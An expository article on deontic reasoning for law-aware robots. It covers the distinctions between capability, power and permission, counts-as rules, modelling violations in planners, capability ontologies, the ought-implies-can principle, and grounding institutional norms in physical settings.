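# Deontic reasoning in law-aware robots: how a robot represents what it can do and what the rules require

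## What deontic reasoning is and what a robot needs for it

Deontic reasoning is reasoning about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. A driver does it at a yellow light, and so does a nurse who checks whether a drug needs a doctor's signature. Deontic logic is the formal study of such reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the comparison between duty and necessity back at least to tenth-century Islamic thought. It treats Georg Henrik von Wright, who published his system in 1951, as the central early figure in modern symbolic deontic logic.

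Deontic reasoning matters for robots because machines now do things that the law regulates when people do them. In *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law* (2016), Prakken mentions self-driving cars, care robots that spill coffee over a tablet or fail to give medication on time, and refrigerators that order food and so have to respect contract law. All of these machines are subject to norms, which are rules about what an agent must, must not or may do, or about what something counts as.

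### A robot at a staff-only gate

In an invented example, a delivery robot reaches a gate with a "staff only" sign. The gate has no lock, and the robot is heavy enough to push it open. The site's rules forbid any vehicle to pass unless someone with authority has admitted it. The site's operator has given that authority to a guard, who sits in a booth beside the gate.

The robot can push the gate, but the rules forbid it. Its capability is what it can bring about with its body, sensors and software under stated conditions. The guard has a power, which is the legal or institutional ability to change someone's rights, duties or permissions. When the guard waves the robot through, the robot gains permission to push the gate, but its capability stays the same. The same gesture from a passer-by doesn't give the robot permission, because the passer-by lacks that power. The robot can't give itself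 permission either, but it can send the booth a request.

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* (2006), call this three-way distinction long established and build a formal framework on it, for markets and negotiations among software agents rather than for robots. They specify physical capabilities, then institutional powers, then permissions, prohibitions and obligations, and finally the sanctions for breaking the rules. In one of their examples, a chairperson closes a meeting by banging the table with a wooden mallet. Other people may be physically able to bang the table too, but doing so closes the meeting only if the person has the power to close it.

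Power and permission often go together, so they are easy to confuse. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* (2023), separate them with a case from canon law, in which a man who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but may no longer use them. Permission can also exist without power, since in some places people may smoke although no institution has given them any power to do so. Suppose the operator has told the guard at the gate to admit no robots after six in the evening, but has not withdrawn the guard's authority. A guard who admits a robot at seven disobeys the instruction, but the robot is still admitted. Another site might write its rules so that the guard's authority ends at six, and waving a robot through after that would have no effect. Artikis and colleagues find no standard relation between powers and permissions, so a designer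 has to look up how each institution relates them.

Much existing software treats lacking permission to do something as being unable to do it. Sileno and colleagues cite database privileges and web-server access rules as examples. This is tolerable where a server controls every means of access, but it is false at an unlocked gate, which a robot can push open just as easily without permission.

### Norms that regulate and norms that constitute

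A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits an action or a state, as the ban on unadmitted vehicles does. A constitutive norm, or counts-as rule, gives a physical fact an institutional meaning but doesn't command anyone to do anything. It has the form "X counts as Y in context C". *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) gives the example that cars count as vehicles in the context of traffic regulation. The guard's wave works on the invented site because of a rule that a wave from the guard on duty counts as admission. The context is usually an institution, such as a market, a hospital or road traffic, which is a set of roles, actions, objects and norms that gives conduct a shared meaning.

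Institutional power is a special case of counting-as. The wave counts as admission because of who waves. Artikis and colleagues take this analysis from work by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot that also started the formal study of counts-as rules.

A regulative norm often cannot be applied to a robot without a constitutive one. For example, we cannot tell whether the ban on vehicles covers a knee-high machine on six wheels until we know whether that machine counts as a vehicle. Prakken observes that legal conflicts arise more often from different interpretations of norms than from competing norms, so an engineer who expects the prohibitions to be the main difficulty may be mistaken.

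### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic usually starts from one operator, O, for "it is obligatory that", and defines the others from it. Let p stand for "the robot passes the gate" and let ¬ mean "not". Then:

- F p = O ¬p. Passing is forbidden if and only if not passing is obligatory.
- P p = ¬O ¬p. Passing is permitted if and only if not passing is not obligatory.

Before the guard waves the robot through, not passing is obligatory (O ¬p), so passing is forbidden (F p). Afterwards, O ¬p no longer holds, so passing is permitted (P p). Passing has not become obligatory, so the robot may also turn round and leave. Logicians call an act optional when neither doing it nor omitting it is obligatory.

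In the traditional scheme, everything is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this division assumes that O p and O ¬p never hold together. Real rules easily violate that assumption. If a delivery contract obliges a courier firm to bring a parcel to a desk behind a gate, and the site's rules forbid entry, the formulas make passing the gate both obligatory and forbidden. The standard system has other problems, including well-known paradoxes, that matter when an engineer chooses a logic.

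The definition of permission also leaves out part of what the law means by the word. Under the formula, a robot at a gate with no rules has permission to pass because nothing forbids it, and so does a robot that the guard has expressly admitted. Broersen and colleagues call it naive to assume that permission is merely the counterpart of obligation, and say the field has abandoned that assumption. Logicians now distinguish explicit permissions, permissions that make an exception to an existing duty, and permissions that limit what anyone may forbid later, as a constitutional right does.

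Traffic law shows why a robot's designer should distinguish prohibitions from permissions. Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), notes that Dutch traffic rules are mostly obligations, with explicit permissions as exceptions: drivers must keep to the right as far as possible, but cyclists may ride in pairs. He reads a speed limit as prohibiting higher speeds, not as permitting every lower speed. Police in California used a separate rule against impeding traffic to stop a self-driving Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Software that stored the limit as "any speed up to 35 is permitted" would have wrongly treated the car's speed as lawful.

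These formulas describe the rules before and after the guard's wave, but they leave out the guard and the guard's power to change the rules. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges in Defining Deontic Logic* considers it too narrow to describe the field as the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. That description excludes any separate logic of legal claims, liberties, powers and immunities, the relations that the jurist Wesley Hohfeld classified.

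### Why the robot's model has to include violations

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It uses a model that lists the possible situations and the actions that lead from one to another. The obvious way to make a planner lawful is to delete the illegal actions from its model. If the model omits "push the gate" whenever nobody has admitted the robot, no plan can contain an unlawful push. Guaranteeing by design that a system will not misbehave is called regimentation, and Prakken calls it the conventional solution for ordinary machines and tools.

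If a robot's forbidden actions are deleted from its options, its model cannot represent a broken rule. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, illustrates this problem with a stop sign. If a programmer writes the norm as a necessity, the car stops in every possible situation, so nobody can break the rule. Yet a car with failed brakes will run the sign, and sometimes stopping would clearly be unsafe. In logical terms, "necessarily p" implies p, whereas O p ("it is obligatory that p") does not. An obligation describes what happens in the acceptable situations, and the actual situation may not be one of them.

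Suppose a trolley bumps the robot from behind and it rolls through the gate. In the pruned model, no action leads to the state "inside without admission", so the planner either has no description of where the robot now is or treats its position as normal, with nothing to correct. But the site may well require a vehicle that enters without admission to stop and report to the booth. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because another duty has been broken, and a model without violations can never trigger one. The planner also can't compare a small breach with a large harm. If someone has collapsed behind the gate and the robot carries a defibrillator, the planner can't consider pushing through, because that option has been removed from the model.

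The alternative is to keep the forbidden action in the planner's model and mark its result. Broersen and colleagues describe a family of logics that do this with a constant, V, meaning "a violation has occurred". Forbidding an action a means asserting [a]V, read as "after any execution of a, V holds". These logics can also express an obligation that p as a kind of counts-as rule, in which the failure of p counts as V. The planner's model then contains the push, the situation beyond the gate and a flag on that situation. The designer can still set the planner to avoid V whenever another course of action is available, and the model can also specify what should happen once V is true.

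Regimentation is still useful. A lock on the gate is inexpensive and needs no logic, and Artikis and colleagues note that an automated auction can block forbidden bids before they are sent. According to Prakken, the method is limited because the more autonomous a system is, the less its designers can foresee its inputs and behaviour, and a guarantee worked out in advance covers only what they foresaw.

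### What the robot has to represent

A robot that is to act lawfully at the gate needs a representation of five things:

1. **Its actions:** pushing the gate, waiting, turning back and sending a request to the booth, each with the conditions under which it works.
2. **The present facts:** a closed gate, a sign, and a person in a booth.
3. **What those facts count as:** the sign as a notice of restricted access, the person as the guard on duty, and the robot itself as a vehicle.
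4. **The norms in force:** the ban on unadmitted vehicles, the exception for admitted ones, and the duty to report after an unlawful entry.
5. **Who may change them:** the guard, who can admit a vehicle, and the operator, who can withdraw the guard's authority.

A gap in the third item can undermine all the others. Dutch law requires road users to follow the instructions of authorised officials and ranks those instructions above traffic signs. According to a 2014 account cited by Prakken, Google's car detected pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped blurs. Such a car could avoid hitting a police officer and still miss the order to stop. That technology is more than a decade old, but it illustrates a general problem, which is that a robot can detect something without recognising it as a person who can change what the robot is permitted to do.

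Older legal software, such as programs that apply tax or benefit law, has worked on a large scale in public administration, where an official first puts the facts into legal terms and can overrule the result. Prakken doubts that the same techniques will work for autonomous systems, which often have no such official. The robot then has to translate sensor readings into legal categories by itself, and in time to act.

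The running software need not contain all five items as explicit rules. A developer can also train a system on many examples of lawful behaviour. Prakken argues that someone must still write the law into the design specification, preferably in formal terms, because the right answer in a given case depends on how the rules rank against one another. He bases this argument on the structure of Dutch traffic law and offers no working system to support it.

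### Whom the law addresses

"The robot must not pass the gate" and "the robot's duty" are shorthand for conduct that the law requires of a maker, an owner or an operator, because the law generally does not treat a robot as a legal person. A robot cannot own property, answer a lawsuit or pay a fine. If the delivery robot passes the gate anyway, the site's manager will complain to the courier firm.

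A speed limit ordinarily works through a driver who sees the sign and slows down. In an autonomous car, no human makes that choice. Prakken concludes in a position paper that legal rules can then no longer be regarded as regulating human behaviour, "since it is not the humans but the machines ...". He also separates the question of who is liable from the question of how to make the machine's behaviour comply, which people often conflate. Even if a human remains fully liable, they still have to ensure that the machine's behaviour keeps them within the law.

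Taken literally, the inference is too strong, because his own next step shows that the rules still bind a person through the machine. The change is in when the rules are applied, since an engineer now does part of that work months ahead and software does the rest on the road.

A designer can often encode a rule before lawyers have agreed on whom it addresses. Dutch law obliges "drivers" to keep right, and with an autonomous car the driver might be the person in the seat, the vehicle or the manufacturer. Prakken notes that a court judging past conduct must settle which it is, whereas the programmer only needs to make the car keep right. Other rules are harder to translate into requirements for the car. A Dutch owner is liable if the car injures a pedestrian or cyclist, even if it broke no traffic rule, unless the accident was due to force majeure, which courts seldom accept. That rule is about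 what the owner must pay, but in practice it means the car should do almost anything reasonable to avoid collisions.

The machine's task also differs from a court's. A judge classifies past conduct, often with disputed evidence, and must give reasons. An autonomous system classifies its own next action, usually in a routine case, and Prakken thinks a log file may be enough if a court later examines its conduct. The system's main purpose is to get a parcel or a passenger somewhere, not to stay within the law. Prakken therefore calls such systems rule-guided rather than rule-governed, and accepts that social convention or common sense may sometimes override a legal rule, as when a whole queue of cars drives slightly above the speed limit.

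That last step is the most contestable part of the paper. A driver who speeds to keep up with traffic personally risks a fine, but a manufacturer that programs its cars to do the same adopts a policy of breaking the law for every car it sells. Prakken's later study does not reject the idea but adds a condition both camps can accept, which is that even a rule-guided system needs a specification of what the law requires.

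Compliance in this sense is narrower than the rule of law, the principle that public, general and reasonably stable laws bind everyone, including officials, and that independent courts can hold anyone to them. A robot could obey every rule in its memory even if the people affected could not find out what those rules were or contest how the robot applied them.

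## Describing what the robot can do

Before a robot's software can check an action against a rule, it needs a description of that action. Engineers usually describe an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and its effects, which hold afterwards. A common notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. For the delivery robot at the staff-only gate, one entry might contain:

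- **Action:** push the gate.
- **Preconditions:** the robot is at the gate, the gate is closed and unlocked, and the battery has charge.
- **Effects:** the gate is open and the robot is on the far side.

The preconditions leave out the guard's admission because the gate opens with or without it. McDermott's maxim for PDDL was "physics, not advice", which Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, take to mean that a model should describe the physical world and not tell the planner how to search. They were concerned with efficient planning rather than law, but the maxim also suits a law-aware robot. Admission belongs with the norms, so that the model still includes pushing the gate open unlawfully as something the robot can do.

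### Duration, failure and side effects

Fox and Long developed PDDL2.1 for a planning competition in 2002, partly to describe actions that take time. A modeller gives each such action a duration and specifies whether each condition must hold at the start, throughout or at the end. In their example of a crane loading a truck, the truck has to stay in place throughout, but the crane only has to be holding the cargo at the end. Fox and Long deliberately allowed the crane to put the cargo down in between so that it could do other work. If an engineer described a hospital robot's medicine delivery in the same way, the robot could leave the medicine on a corridor table for ten minutes without violating any condition in the model.

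The language also allows effects only at the start or the end of an action. Suppose that passing the gate takes eight seconds and the robot blocks a fire lane from the third second to the sixth. To represent the obstruction, the modeller has to split the action into shorter ones. Fox and Long accept that remedy, but *The Case for Durative Actions* (2011) criticises the restriction because splitting the action makes the planner do extra work to rejoin the pieces.

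A robot's actions can also fail. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes a simulated café robot that can pick up an item if its arm is empty, it has charge, and it is at the item's location. An attempt leaves the robot holding the item with probability 0.7, out of charge with probability 0.2, and unchanged with probability 0.1. If attempts were independent, three in a row would succeed only about 34% of the time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a plan can also be correct on paper but fail because the arm cannot make the movement. The kind of failure matters legally, as well as its frequency. A robot that grasps nothing can try again, but one that loses its charge in a fire exit blocks the exit and can't move out of the way.

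Many systems leave these probabilities out. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) describes a common approach, which is to model every skill as if it always worked and to replan whenever the robot observes something unexpected. This keeps the computation manageable, but the planner cannot weigh one possible outcome against another. A robot can recover from a missed grasp by replanning, but replanning after a collision comes too late to prevent the harm. A comparison in *SkillWrapper* (2025) shows that methods that learn action models from data also commonly assume that skills always work.

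Side effects are easy to miss because modellers keep descriptions short by listing only what an action changes, and the planner treats everything else as unchanged. If a modeller forgets that the opening gate swings across a cycle path, the planner treats the path as clear rather than uncertain.

### Waiting, stopping and leaving things undone

The law also judges some failures to act, as when Prakken's care robot does not give medication on time. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), a work of moral theory, writes "agent a does not do b" as ¬Does(a, b). It treats omissions as possible causes, though it notes that philosophers dispute this. The formula does not distinguish a robot that withholds a dose from one that is busy on another ward or one that someone has switched off.

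Refraining is narrower than not acting. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) uses a family of logics whose basic operator, [i]φ, means that agent i sees to it that φ. An agent refrains when it sees to it that it does not see to it that φ, written [i]¬[i]φ. An investigator who wants to know why a patient missed a dose needs to know whether the robot refrained from giving it or was merely absent. The hospital's duty to the patient may cover both cases, so a designer has reason to represent both.

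The robot can compare acting with not acting only if its model includes waiting as an option that has consequences. In the simplest planning models, the world changes only when the robot does something, so waiting always looks harmless. If a dose is due at nine o'clock, the model needs a clock or an outside event that turns "due" into "overdue" while the robot waits. Fox and Long allowed spontaneous events only in the most expressive level of their planning language, which the 2002 competition did not use.

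A robot's description of what it can do must also cover stopping. *Ontology-Driven Robotic Specification Synthesis* (2026) allows an action to end in three ways: the robot reaches the desired state, something malfunctions, or a necessary resource or capability becomes unavailable. A law-aware robot must also be able to stop an action that is going well when a rule or a person with authority requires it. But stopping can be unsafe. For example, a robot that obeys an order to stop halfway through lifting a patient leaves the patient suspended in the air.

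### Inferring capabilities from parts and tools

An action model describes what happens when a robot acts, but someone still has to establish which robots are equipped for the action. Ontologies can help here. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations, from which a program called a reasoner can derive further facts. Dussard, Sarthou and Clodic (2023), in *Ontological Component-based Description of Robot Capabilities*, use one to infer a robot's capabilities from its parts. They illustrate it with the humanoid robot Pepper:

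1. The engineer lists the parts. Pepper has a head, the head has a camera, and Pepper runs an object-tracking program. The relation "has component" is transitive, so the reasoner concludes that Pepper itself has a camera.
2. The engineer defines each capability by what it requires. Locating objects requires a camera and an object tracker. Pointing by hand requires a hand and the capability to locate objects.
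3. The engineer creates one separate entry for Pepper's capabilities and links it to Pepper. A chained relation makes every component of Pepper available to that entry, and the reasoner then files the entry under each capability whose requirements those components meet. Without the separate entry, the reasoner would classify Pepper itself as a capability.
4. The engineer treats held tools in a similar way. A screwdriver offers a screwing capability, so when Pepper holds one, the reasoner adds screwing to what Pepper can do.

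In many earlier systems, a program had to check whether the robot had the right parts each time it considered an action. Here the list of capabilities follows from the robot's parts.

Dussard and colleagues give only the worked illustration and report no experiment. They acknowledge that the inferred capabilities describe a robot in a neutral situation. The pattern does not check whether an object is too heavy, the hand is already full, or the tracking software has crashed.

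### OntoBOT: from a task to a robot that can do it

*An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues, 2025) presents OntoBOT, an ontology that breaks an activity such as preparing breakfast into procedures, steps and single actions. Each action applies to an object and requires one or more affordances. Fetching a spoon, for example, involves opening a drawer and grasping the spoon, so the drawer has to be openable and the spoon graspable.

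In the ontology, programs on the robot exchange messages, which invoke capabilities, and each capability enables certain affordances. An action is feasible when the object offers the required affordance and the robot has a capability that enables it. Tomic and colleagues use a similar relation between agents, behaviours and objects to connect robots with institutional roles.

Martorana and colleagues tested OntoBOT by running six questions as database queries over hand-built descriptions of two kitchen activities and four robots. No robot carried out either activity. The results showed that only TIAGo could prepare breakfast, which requires grasping, holding, placing, pouring, opening and closing. TIAGo and HSR could both tidy the kitchen afterwards, which involves no pouring. The results also showed which steps the other robots could not perform, and why.

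Two of the answers show how much depends on the way each robot is described. The UR3, a robotic arm with no wheels or legs, was found able to serve food. Moving around the kitchen is not among the six affordances, so this answer holds only if everything is within the arm's reach. The paper describes Stretch, a logistics robot, as able to hold objects and reports no evidence that it can open or close things. In the results, however, Stretch can open and close things and fails because it cannot hold them. It fails every step on either version, so the table of results is the same, but anyone who relied on the stated reason would fix the wrong problem.

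OntoBOT does not yet represent the state of the kitchen before and after an action. Martorana and colleagues leave this to future work. OntoBOT therefore complements a model of preconditions and effects but can't replace one.

Neither ontology represents legal status. Pepper gains the screwing capability when it picks up the screwdriver, whether or not it has permission to work on the machine in front of it. In OntoBOT, a cupboard is openable whether it holds cereal or controlled drugs.

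### How fine the description should be

Every description of what a robot can do leaves out some detail, and the designer has to choose how much. Wertheim and Brafman give the example of a planner that works with the location "kitchen" while the navigation software beneath it needs x and y coordinates. When a robot has to follow rules, those rules partly determine how much detail to include.

A hospital rule might allow a robot to hand medicine only to the patient named on the label. The action "move arm" is too fine-grained for this rule because it mentions neither medicine nor recipient, and the same movement could give a pill to the patient, give it to a visitor or put it in a bin. "Assist patient" is too broad because it also covers fetching water and adjusting a pillow. "Hand medicine m to person p" fits because it includes the medicine and the recipient, which the rule mentions. Whoever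 turns the legal text into rules can then check that each rule applies to an action the robot has.

One way to test a description is to look for two situations that the rule distinguishes but the description does not. Verma and colleagues define abstraction as a function from detailed physical states to logical states, which consist only of true or false statements. If that function maps both "wheels 5 cm before the kerb" and "wheels 5 cm past the kerb" to "at the kerb", no rule written in terms of the logical states can permit stopping in one position and forbid it in the other.

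A single level of description will rarely be enough. The rule about medicine doesn't belong with arm movements, but a limit on how hard the arm may press against a patient does. The modelling language also restricts what can be described. PDDL2.1 doesn't accept arbitrary numbers as action arguments, so a modeller can't write "drive at speed v" for every possible v. The modeller could instead define a few speed bands, ideally with one boundary exactly at the legal limit.

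### When inability is an excuse

A Roman legal maxim holds that there is no obligation to do the impossible. Philosophers call the idea "ought implies can". It seems obvious until someone asks what "can" means, and van Berkel and Lyon distinguish ten answers. Let φ be "the robot stops before the kerb". They write ⊗φ for "φ ought to be the case for the agent" and ◇φ for "φ can still become true". Four of the ten readings are:

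- **Actual possibility, ⊗φ → ◇φ:** the robot may still come to a stop in time, whoever or whatever brings that about.
- **Ability, ⊗φ → ◇[i]φ:** the robot has a choice that guarantees it will stop in time.
- **Control, ⊗φ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ):** the robot can guarantee that it stops and can also guarantee that it doesn't.
- **Normative ability, ⊗φ → ⊗◇[i]φ:** the robot ought to be able to guarantee that it stops.

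van Berkel and Lyon do not pick a winner. They prove which readings commit a person to which others: whoever accepts the ability reading must also accept actual possibility, for example, while normative ability is independent of both. The control reading fits engineered machines badly. If an engineer installs a governor that keeps a robot below the speed limit, the robot can no longer exceed it, and on this reading the robot has no duty to stay below it. The duty would then have to rest on the people who could remove the governor.

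An invented example shows what the ability reading can do to a safety rule. A robot travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react, and brakes at 1.5 m/s². For speed v, delay t and braking rate a, its stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a) = (1.5 × 0.2) + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m.

Suppose the robot's sensor detects a kerb 0.8 m ahead and the robot can't stop in time. Under the ability reading, it has no duty to stop when it detects the kerb, so it can roll over the edge without breaking the rule.

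Few people would accept that result, because the robot could have been going more slowly. Setting the stopping distance to 0.8 m gives

0.2v + v²/3 = 0.8,

and so v is about 1.27 m/s, rounded down. The robot must already be travelling at or below that speed when the kerb comes into range, which means that the duty to stop has become an earlier duty to slow down. This earlier duty can't wait for the robot to detect a kerb. A robot with an accurate map could start braking 1.05 m away, but without one it has to keep to the lower speed wherever there might be a kerb. If rain halves the detection range to 0.4 m, the highest safe speed falls to about 0.83 m/s. "Can stop before a kerb" is thus a capability only under stated conditions, and the designer has to state them.

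van Berkel and Lyon's logic cannot express this argument directly. They define ability by the choices available at the present moment, and their logic has no representation of time, so it cannot record that an agent threw an ability away a second ago. The normative-ability reading comes closest, since it would at least allow the criticism that the robot ought to have been able to stop. A designer still has to work out when the robot should have slowed down.

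To decide whether an inability excuses a robot's failure to comply, it helps to ask whether an earlier choice would have kept compliance possible, and whether the robot's software or its makers had reason to foresee that the duty might arise. There may be no such choice if a well-maintained brake fails without warning or a runaway trolley knocks the robot off the pavement. But an earlier choice could have prevented the failure if the robot was moving too fast for its sensor's range, nobody had charged its battery, or its load was above the rated limit. The maker can calculate the stopping distance before selling the robot, so it could hardly claim that the need to stop at a kerb was unforeseeable.

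Even if the robot is excused for failing to stop, it is still required to try. If it brakes as soon as it can, it reaches the kerb at about 0.87 m/s with a third of its original kinetic energy, which could make a considerable difference to someone standing below. Some legal consequences, such as a Dutch car owner's liability to injured pedestrians, hardly depend on ability.

### How errors in the description show up

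Verma and colleagues define two properties that help classify mistakes in a capability model. A model is sound if every change it contains can really happen, and complete if it contains every change that can really happen. An overstated capability makes a model unsound, while an unlisted action or a missing side effect makes it incomplete.

A planner can overstate what a robot can do, just as a written list of its abilities can. Some robots now use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to turn spoken or written instructions into plans. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave such models 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or query. Some were physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Others required an ability the robot lacked, such as smelling an orange without a smell sensor. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash,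 abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5%, rising to 93.6% with better prompting.

Those percentages also cover ambiguous requests and false premises, so they don't measure overstated capability alone. The models planned from still images, and no robot carried out the plans. Every instruction called for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. The low initial rates are still a good reason to check a plan against a separate list of capabilities before the robot starts.

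A good test score doesn't settle the matter either. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that software agents needed and found that the agents frequently carried on, sometimes with correct output. In 91% of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had produced an answer without using any of the required tools, possibly from memory. A robot can't do a physical task from memory, but a similar test would still be useful. It would remove one of the robot's parts and check whether the robot reports that it can no longer do the job.

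Side effects missing from a robot's description of its actions tend to show up only when it performs several actions in sequence. In the tests of *RoboQuest* (2026), where robots search for and handle objects, 7–13% of errors were cases in which the intended action succeeded but disturbed something the task depended on. Tests of single skills could not reveal these failures. The figure probably understates how often side effects would break the law, because a disturbance that breaks a rule without spoiling the task would not count as an error.

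Experiments can uncover some missing effects. Verma and colleagues' method takes each statement in a given vocabulary and considers whether an action makes it true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. It then devises a test for which these candidates predict different results, runs the test, usually in a simulator, and discards those that predicted wrongly. The method can learn only effects that the vocabulary can express. Without a term for "the patient is visible from the corridor", it cannot learn that opening a curtain exposes the patient.

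*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) presents a method that lets a robot form hypotheses about objects, properties and effects missing from its model, then test them by acting. Such tests are useful in a kitchen but risky if the hypothesis is that opening a door sets off a fire alarm. The method also assumes that the robot's model and the real world have the same set of actions, so it doesn't look for actions missing from the model.

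Tools can add such actions. Suppose the site locks the staff-only gate, and a member of staff leaves a keycard in the delivery robot's parcel tray. The robot can now open the gate by driving up to the card reader. The component-based pattern would infer this capability only if someone had recorded that the card provides it. A prohibition on "pushing the gate" wouldn't cover using the card, but a prohibition on being inside without admission would cover both routes if the model lists entry as an effect of driving up to the reader with the card on board.

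## Linking the robot's behaviour to roles and institutional facts

A capability model can predict that the delivery robot will end up on the far side of the gate, but not whether going there will count as a delivery or a trespass. The robot's movements are the same in both cases. Which one it is depends on the rules that people accept about the site, the gate and the robot.

Some of these are counts-as rules, like the one that makes the guard's wave an admission. According to the philosopher John Searle (2007), in *What Is an Institution?*, such rules let people create institutional facts by collectively accepting them. In his formula, "X counts as Y in C", X is an object, a person or a state of affairs, and Y is a status that allows X to do something its physical structure alone could not do. For example, a banknote can buy a battery only because people accept it as money. The status applies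 only in the context C. A line can count as the goal line during a game of football (Smit and Buekens, 2023), but crossing it when no game is being played does not score a goal.

Three movements of a robot fit the formula like this:

- **Paying:** handing over a banknote counts as paying in the context of a sale.
- **Voting:** putting a paper in a box counts as voting in the context of an election.
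- **Trespassing:** rolling past a boundary without permission counts as trespassing in the context of the rules about land.

Whether a movement counts as paying, voting or trespassing depends on more than the movement itself. Handing over a banknote as a birthday present is not a payment, a paper put in a ballot box is a vote only if it comes from someone entitled to cast one, and entering a property is trespassing only if done without permission. A robot that records only "arm extended, note released" therefore can't work out whether it has paid.

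In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Smith and Searle (2003) debate whether the formula covers every institutional fact. Barry Smith objects that money in a bank account has no physical X. The bank's computer disk holds a record of the money, but nobody can spend the record, and a debt can exist without one. If a robot pays by bank transfer, its designer has to link "pay" to a change in the bank's records and allow for errors in those records.

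In Smith's example, people treated the Berlin Wall as the border in almost every context, but the official border lay some metres away on the West Berlin side. Anyone who walked up to the Wall from West Berlin had already crossed the border. Similarly, the staff-only gate might stand a few metres inside the site's legal boundary. A robot whose map treats the gate as the boundary would then be trespassing while it waited outside the gate.

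Smith also imagines a man who murders a house owner and alters the property register. Everyone counts him as the owner, but he isn't. "Counts as" can mean "people treat it as" or "it is, under the rules". A lawful robot needs to know what something is under the rules, but it will often have evidence only of how people treat it.

### From abstract norms to concrete procedures

Legislators write in general terms so that a rule can cover many situations and last a long time. Grossi and Dignum, in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, examine the difficulty this causes for software that runs auctions and marketplaces. A ban on age discrimination is easy to write in deontic logic as F(discriminate(x, y, age)), but the software has no action called "discriminate" for an engineer to block. It sorts applicants, sets prices and sends rejections, so someone has to establish which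 of those actions amount to discrimination.

Grossi and Dignum's solution is to treat counts-as rules as translation rules between levels of abstraction:

□ᵢA ⇝ □ⱼB, where level i is more concrete than level j.

This means that if A holds at level i, one may conclude that B holds at level j, unless that would contradict something else at level j. The main example comes from Spanish rules on organ transplants, which require a living donor to consent. Signing form 32 counts as consenting in that context but not elsewhere.

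The arrow stands for a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless a stronger applicable rule defeats it. For example, signing form 32 counts as consent, but signing it under threat does not. Grossi and Dignum give priority to the more specific rule, and they note that legal systems also rank rules by the authority behind them or by their date.

Translation rules can form chains. Spanish hospitals have to check that a living donor is of legal age, which general Spanish law sets at eighteen. In Grossi and Dignum's example, a hospital in Valencia adds a rule that accepts an identity card as proof that the donor is eighteen. A robot at the reception desk could read the card, conclude that the donor is eighteen, and from that conclude that the donor is of legal age.

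Grossi and Dignum write both of those steps with the same arrow, but only one of them creates a legal fact. Turning eighteen makes someone an adult in law, whereas an identity card is only evidence of age and may be forged. If it is, the hospital's database will list a child donor as an adult. An engineer who uses this method should therefore mark which rules create a legal fact and which only provide evidence of it.

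Grossi and Dignum's logic also doesn't restrict what can count as what. They remark that signing a form is a reasonable way to give consent and wearing a red hat is not, but a rule that counts wearing a red hat as consent would be just as well formed. They suggest using ontologies to exclude such rules, but leave this to future work. The paper is a formal study with examples from legislation and tests no software. It also leaves open how a procedure carries out a norm, which is what a robot's designer most needs to know.

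### Joining an institution to a physical setting

In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) developed a framework for linking a robot's behaviour to roles and institutional facts. They describe the institution and the physical setting separately and then join the two, so that one set of norms can govern many different robots and people.

The **institution** is a tuple ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩. In football, the artifacts include the ball and the goals, the roles include goalkeeper and referee, and the actions include defending and scoring. A norm consists of a qualifier applied to one or more triples:

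q(role, act, target), where the target is an artifact or another role.

Tomic and colleagues use three kinds of norm. Obligation norms require an action, as in must(Goalkeeper, Defend, OwnGoal). Modal norms govern where, with what or in what order agents should act, using qualifiers such as *at*, *use* and *before*. Cardinality norms set the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role.

The **domain** is a tuple ⟨A, O, B, F, R⟩, which describes a particular place and whoever is in it:

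- A is the set of agents, which may be people or robots.
- O is the set of physical objects.
- B is the set of behaviours, such as *give* or *moveTo*.
- F is the set of affordances. Each one is a triple of an agent, a behaviour, and an object or another agent.
- R is the set of state variables, which record changing facts such as the position of a ball or whether a behaviour is active.

A capability ontology could supply some of the affordances. The state variables make it possible to describe events over time. A trajectory, written τ, gives the value of every state variable at every moment in a given period.

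The **grounding** connects the institution to the domain. It assigns agents to roles (role grounding), links institutional actions to behaviours (action grounding), and links artifacts to objects (artifact grounding). Children starting a football game in a meadow might agree that two trees are the goalposts and that Tom is the goalkeeper. A robot team can play under the same norms with a different grounding. Tomic and colleagues identify grounding with Searle's counts-as relation, because grounding gives a physical thing its institutional meaning.

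### Executable obligations, admissible groundings and adherent trajectories

Let A(role) be the agents that hold a role, B(act) the behaviours linked to an action, and O(art) the objects linked to an artifact. An obligation must(role, act, art) is executable if and only if

∀a ∈ A(role) ∃b ∈ B(act) ∃o ∈ O(art): (a, b, o) ∈ F.

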